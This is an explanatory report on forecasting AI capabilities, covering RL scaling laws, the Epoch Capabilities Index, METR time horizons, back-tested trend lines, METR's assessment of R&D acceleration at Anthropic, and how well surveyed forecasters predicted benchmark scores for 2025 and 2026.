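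Cheng and colleagues tested two types of curve on their own RL runs: a sigmoid and a straight line in the logarithm of compute. Extrapolation was reliable up to about twice the compute for maths and the average across their tests, but less reliable for coding and planning. Outside language models, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size and training settings follow power laws in compute, and adds that there is little work on RL scaling laws.

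Growth in RL compute may also be hard to extrapolate. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI increased it more than tenfold between o1 and o3. A LessWrong comment, *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, argues that developers could grow it this fast only because they started from so little, and that the resulting speedup in progress could end once RL uses about as much compute as pretraining. In that case, RL would have moved the longer trend forward only once, by less than a year. Forecasters who extrapolated from the period of fast progress would then overestimate performance, after years in which ignoring RL led to underestimates.

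### Joining the two stages

A forecast made before training starts would also need a formula linking the base model to the RL curve. Khatri and colleagues leave this to future work, but their results show that the base model matters. Llama 4 Scout reached a much higher ceiling than the smaller model and overtook it with a sixth of the RL compute. So pretraining loss may still help predict what RL can achieve, though not how much RL a developer will do. Larsen and colleagues consider it unclear how far post-training can go without better base models.

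For now, a developer can finish pretraining, run part of the RL and extrapolate the performance curve, but an outsider can't do any of this before the model is released.

The curve also predicts the pass rate on problems like those in training, which is the wrong measure for most purposes. In the main run, scores on a separate maths contest rose along with this pass rate. But when Khatri and colleagues used small batches of problems, benchmark scores stopped improving early while the pass rate on problems held out from the training set kept rising.

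Performance is harder to predict across subjects than within one. Cheng and colleagues gave a Qwen model and a Gemma model the same maths training. Both got better at maths, but on many other tasks their scores moved in opposite directions. A forecaster could not have told from the maths results alone which model would get worse elsewhere. Frontier training is also much more varied than these experiments. According to 机器之心, Anthropic uses thousands of different RL environments, and nobody has published a scaling law for a mixture like that.

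Some evidence suggests the same unevenness in frontier models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* finds that progress on several measures sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared. But an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, showed no speedup, and a single straight line fitted it best. In WeirdML V2, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL training has not focused on such conditions. It also warns that heavier RL, longer reasoning and more computation at answer time all arrived within a few months, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

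## Forecasting from trends over time, scored in 2025 and 2026

A forecaster who can't know a coming model's compute, loss or post-training can still plot past results against release dates and extend the trend line, as Pimpale and colleagues did with Chatbot Arena ratings. The slope reflects everything that has been improving, including hardware, algorithms and reinforcement learning, so the forecaster doesn't have to estimate each part and only has to assume that their combined progress will continue at the same pace.

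A trend line fitted to scores on one benchmark soon reaches the maximum score, so most trend forecasts of general performance use a measure that can keep rising, usually the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or METR's time horizon.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI puts models and benchmarks on one scale. Its method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who gave every model an ability and every benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and assumed that

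score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

Here σ is again a sigmoid. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point.

Ho and colleagues estimated all these numbers together from 1,324 scores, which covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Most models were scored on only some of the benchmarks, but the overlaps make it possible to place them all on one scale, including GPT-2 and GPT-5, even if no single benchmark suits both. The fit uses neither dates nor training compute, so it doesn't force ability to rise steadily over time.

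On the original scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, they would score 23%, 57% and 88%.

The best models' ability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). A gain of 0.55 units is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI publishes the index on a different scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Based on those two models' scores, one original unit equals about 24 points, so 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year.

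A single estimate of overall ability doesn't capture a model's particular strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than its overall ability estimate implied, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower than its estimate implied. On GeoBench, which also involves images, Google's models did better than expected and several Claude models did worse.

### How METR measures a time horizon

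The time horizon uses a unit that is easier to picture, human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed tracking the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself is often several times faster.

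METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures time horizons. The test has more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts. It then runs each model six times on every task, fits a falling S-shaped curve to success against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The professionals know little about a task beforehand, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new employee could do in two hours than to what someone who knows the code could do.

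*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) reports that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, though the horizons differed greatly by kind of work.

The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula linking them on about 60% of the models that had both and tested it on the rest, where ability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon:

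time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × ability − 4.58)

This gives a time horizon of about three hours for GPT-5, compared with METR's estimate of two hours and 17 minutes. An ability gain of 0.55 units multiplies the time horizon by 7.6, so linear growth in ability corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

### What the line before reasoning models missed

In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the record-setting reasoning and non-reasoning models, using the index as it stood on 1 September 2026. The record rose by about 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and about 14 for reasoning models.

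The table shows how far off a forecaster would have been by extending the earlier trend for one year. It compares several forecasts with the actual result in September 2025, when GPT-5 was the leading model with 150 points. The second and fourth rows are new fits to Epoch AI's published scores, and the third extends Epoch AI's own line.

| Forecast | Pace, points a year | Predicted for September 2025 | Miss |
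|---|---|---|---|
| No change from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0 | 130 | 20 |
| Line through five record-setters, March 2023 to June 2024 | 2.3 | 131.5 | 18.5 |
| Epoch AI's non-reasoning line, March 2023 to February 2025 | 6.4 | 139 | 11 |
| Line through nine record-setters, December 2021 to May 2024 | 8.3 | 141 | 9 |

All the forecasts were much too low, and the choice of starting date changed the error by a factor of two. A forecast starting from GPT-4 would hardly have beaten the assumption of no progress, because GPT-4 was so far ahead of other models at its release that a trend line starting there looks almost flat. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year. The lead then changed 17 times, and the typical model kept it for about seven weeks.

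Epoch AI's line did better than the line through five models partly because it includes models released after the year had begun, so nobody could have drawn it in September 2024.

It isn't certain that reasoning models caused the change. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated the date of the break from the data. In the best fit, scores rose 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and 15.5 a year after that. The 90% interval for the break ended in August 2024, before OpenAI released any reasoning model. A misdated score may be one reason the estimate is so early. In that dataset, Gemini 1.5 Pro has 132 points in May 2024, but in the later dataset the May version has 127 and a September version has about 133. Moving the score of 132 to September would probably make the estimated break later.

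The evidence for some kind of break in the trend is reasonably good. When Epoch AI resampled the record-setting models, two joined lines fit better than a single line in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on the penalty for the extra constants. But Epoch AI did not test a smoothly accelerating curve, which might fit equally well and would lead to a different forecast.

### Ten months on the new line

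Extending the faster trend worked very well once it was under way. In a new back-test on Epoch AI's current scores, a line through the six record-setting reasoning models from o1-mini to GPT-5 rises by 14 points a year. The table shows the line's predictions for some later records.

| Record-setter | Release | ECI | Predicted by the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 152.6 |
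| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 158.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.1 |

For all seven record-setting models after GPT-5, the forecasts were off by an average of about one point, compared with 6.8 points for a forecast of no change. This is one of the best results for any method of forecasting models from several companies, and the method needed only dates and earlier scores.

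This is still a back-test, because the starting point was chosen with the knowledge that the pace had changed in 2024, and the scores of the six older models have been re-estimated with later data. A forecaster in August 2025 would have had only six data points and no way to know that the pace would hold. The test also covers only days on which a model set a record. On 1 September 2026, for example, the line was at 165 points, but the best model in the data was still Fable 5, nearly three points lower.

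### Does a faster trend mean faster progress?

Ability has no natural unit. Ho and colleagues point out that multiplying every ability and difficulty by some number, and dividing every slope by the same number, leaves the fit of their equation unchanged. So they had to fix the scale arbitrarily, by giving the benchmark WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

That arbitrariness is harmless because stretching the whole scale changes the old and new pace by the same factor. The shape of the sigmoid matters more. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 88% to 95% count as the same gain in ability under the sigmoid, but the first is about three times as large in raw score. The data don't determine which measure of ability is right, and a different curve could make the same history look more or less like an acceleration.

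The choice of benchmarks can have a similar effect. Developers of new benchmarks pick questions that separate the current models, and many of the tests introduced from 2024 on involve maths, programming and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are particularly good at. If such tests influence the index more than before, the trend may bend upwards partly because the index now measures something different. Epoch AI found no speedup on WeirdML V2, the set of unusual machine learning tasks, which is consistent with this explanation, though one benchmark can't confirm it.

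The relative size of gains in time horizon also depends on the unit. GPT-4's horizon was about five minutes, GPT-5's was 137 minutes, and that of Claude Opus 4.5, released less than four months after GPT-5, was 289 minutes. The gain from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 was larger than the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in minutes, but much smaller in doublings (1.1 compared with 4.7).

METR's own revision shows how much the estimated trend depends on the tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, at 196 days, but the estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. This raised the estimated growth in the horizon from a factor of 4.6 a year to 6.9, although the models were mostly the same. The new estimate is still within the old one's range of 129 to 211 days, so the two don't contradict each other. *METR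 Time Horizons* used the new data to put the current pace at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027.

Forecasts can still be scored despite this objection. Someone who predicts an ECI of 160 can compare the prediction with the published index whether or not the points are equal steps in ability, and the no-change baseline is in the same units. The objection is more serious for claims such as "AI is improving twice as fast" and for attempts to infer practical consequences from a predicted index. Refitting the index also changes models' scores slightly. Between two versions of the data, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 154.0 to 153.1 and GPT-5.2 rose from 152.0 to 153.3, so forecast errors of about a point mean little.

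### A hit and a miss nine days apart

In April 2026, Anthropic compared the AECI scores of two new models with a straight line fitted to the scores of eight earlier models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6 in February. The line rose by 13.6 points a year.

Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 1.0 point above the line, within the usual scatter. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced nine days earlier, scored 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend.

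If Opus 4.6 was exactly on the trend line, a forecast of no change would have missed Opus 4.7 by 3.6 points and Mythos Preview by about 8. Using the trend instead would have removed about 70% of that error for Opus 4.7 and less than 30% for Mythos Preview. The same line would therefore have given a good forecast from February to April for "the next Opus" but a poor one for "Anthropic's best model".

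Mythos Preview was also a poor basis for estimating a new trend. Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 if the faster pace began with Opus 4.5, or 4.3 if it began with Opus 4.6. A single unusually strong model could reflect a lasting change of pace or a one-time gain, and at that point nobody outside Anthropic could tell which.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published more data in November 2026 in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed staff and had access to data on training, compute and unreleased models.

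METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the report quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* More broadly, METR estimated that improvement on well-specified tasks had sped up by a factor of about two (range 1.3 to 3), or about two years of progress at the old pace in one year.

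METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup. A forecaster who knew exactly how much compute Anthropic would use would therefore have missed it if they relied on the old relation between compute and scores. METR thought that most of the speedup, perhaps 80%, came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it called this figure very uncertain. In informal polls, staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, since people gave them quickly and one person's speedup does not carry over to a whole company.

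Even if the pace of improvement rises to 1.9 times its old level on the first day of the forecast, a calendar forecast that assumes the old pace still predicts 1/1.9, or 53%, of the gain. With an old pace of 13.6 points a year, that forecast would be about 12 points too low after a year, while a forecast of no change would be about 26 points too low.

METR also listed reasons why it might have overstated the change. AECI consists of tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast. Outsiders can't examine much of the evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic removed from the public version most of what METR had found most informative.

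How does this fit with the public ECI, where a steady 14 points a year predicted the records up to June 2026 so well? The likely answer is that Anthropic sped up while the industry's best score did not. Epoch AI's data show Anthropic's best model gaining about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, then 22 points a year until Fable 5 came out in June. In September 2025 Anthropic was three points behind OpenAI, and by June it was in front. A company can improve faster than the frontier for as long as it is catching up. (Anthropic released nothing stronger in the next three months, so the pace measured to the end of August is only about 17 points a year.)

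METR also had scores that were not public. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added Anthropic's recent internal models. Mowshowitz also notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR saw no convincing sign that algorithms, compute or data would become a bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its view had changed several times during the assessment.

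### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

Most people who forecast from a trend adjust it for what they believe about coming models. A survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, shows how well this worked over one year. At the end of 2024 and in the first weeks of 2025, 421 people predicted the best scores that models would reach by the end of 2025. Epoch AI later compared their predictions with the results.

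OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which changed several of the starting scores. The table uses the updated scores. OSWorld tests simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. FrontierMath consists of several hundred extremely hard maths problems.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | End of 2025 | Share of the no-change error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
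| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 23% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |

On the four tests scored in percent, the median forecasts were off by 10 points on average, while a forecast of no change would have been off by 30. That is a good result for a year in which scores changed so much.

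A baseline that assumes models would halve their remaining errors on each test comes much closer. It gives 86%, 67.5%, 62% and 62%, with an average miss of 13 points, and beats the median on every test except FrontierMath. The comparison is a little unfair because the rule was picked after the results were known, but it suggests that much of the forecasters' advantage came from expecting large gains, and less from knowing which benchmark would improve the most.

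The FrontierMath forecast also looks better than it was. Its near-perfect figure of 40% combines forecasts made before and after o3, whose errors cancelled out. The median forecast made before o3, when the best score was 2%, was about 30% too low, and the median made after o3 was about 10% too high. The starting score of 24% was OpenAI's own measurement, and the highest score Epoch AI recorded for o3 was 18.7%.

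A different problem with OSWorld is that the test changed after forecasters made their predictions. Its developers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, and a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages, which can also change.

The forecasts failed most clearly on Cybench. Epoch AI read a few dozen forecasters' explanations and found two likely reasons. Many had judged the benchmark hard without extending its existing trend, and many had expected companies not to publicize high hacking scores. On RE-Bench, forecasters who relied on earlier rates of improvement tended to give predictions in the middle of the range, though they measured those rates differently and reached different numbers.

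Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The ranges contained the result 87% of the time for both RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% for OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench. The average is 81%, so the people who gave ranges judged their uncertainty about benchmarks well. They did worse on the combined revenue of three AI companies, where only 58% of the ranges contained the result.

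These forecasters were not typical members of the public. AI Digest found them mainly through X and its newsletter, and almost three quarters said they had some experience in AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Although progress was fast that year, this half scored slightly worse than the rest, by a margin that could easily be chance.

### Todd's review and the jump on FrontierMath

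Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, judged forecasts much less favorably in an October 2026 review of 18 months of predictions, "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it". The public and superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected too little.

Todd included himself. He was more optimistic about AI than most, but had forecast that models would reach only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. If his figure and the survey's refer to the same set of problems, models had already passed 32% by the end of 2025.

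The two reviews conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The survey covers forecasts for 2025 by people who mostly expected rapid progress, while Todd's review includes a wider range of forecasters and extends into 2026. On FrontierMath, the survey's median forecast for December 2025 was right, and the score then more than doubled over the next nine months.

One simple trend forecast for 2026 assumes the same gain as in 2025 on the log-odds scale, which allows for the ceiling at 100%. The forecast depends almost entirely on which score counts as the start of 2025.

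| Score taken as the start of 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2% (before o3) | 96% |
| 18.7% (o3, tested by Epoch AI) | 67% |
| 24% (o3, tested by OpenAI) | 60% |

The forecast in the first row is close to the actual score, and the other two are far too low. In January 2026 a forecaster would have had good arguments for all three. The choice depended on whether to treat o3's jump as exceptional or assume that something similar would happen again.

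### Forecasts for the end of 2026

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, published median forecasts for 31 December 2026 that included an ECI of 169 and a 50% time horizon of 24 hours. When she made them, the best ECI was about 154 and was growing by 15.5 points a year, so her ECI forecast is almost exactly a straight-line extrapolation.

Cotra's forecast looks likely to be close. Epoch AI's trend line reaches 169.9 at the end of the year, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176. The best model in its September data had 162.5, but stronger models have come out since. Anthropic's AECI can be used to roughly estimate their scores. From o3 to Fable 5, ECI rose by 15.4 points and AECI by 20.9, and Fable 5.2 scored 9.5 AECI points more than Fable 5. At the same ratio, Fable 5.2 would have an ECI of about 169.5. In that case, a forecast of no change would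 have missed by more than 15 points, and Cotra's by less than one.

She was further off on FrontierMath. She expected its three main tiers to reach about 80%, because progress usually slows as scores approach the maximum. If the 94% is for those tiers, her forecast was 14 points too low, but a forecast of no change from 40.7% would have been 53 points too low.

The forecast of 24 hours is harder to check. It started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of four hours and 49 minutes, a very uncertain value with an interval from 1.8 to 20 hours. That horizon would grow to about 20 hours by the end of 2026 if it doubled every 196 days, METR's estimate for the period since 2019, or to about 40 hours if it doubled every 131 days, the pace since 2023. Cotra's middle range ran from 15 hours to roughly 40.

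METR's current tasks are too easy to show which of these numbers is right. In January 2026, METR said that the newest models failed on relatively few of them. In May, when it added an early version of Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find out whether a model's horizon is 20 hours or 40, METR would need many more tasks that take a person several days, and would have to pay people to complete them.
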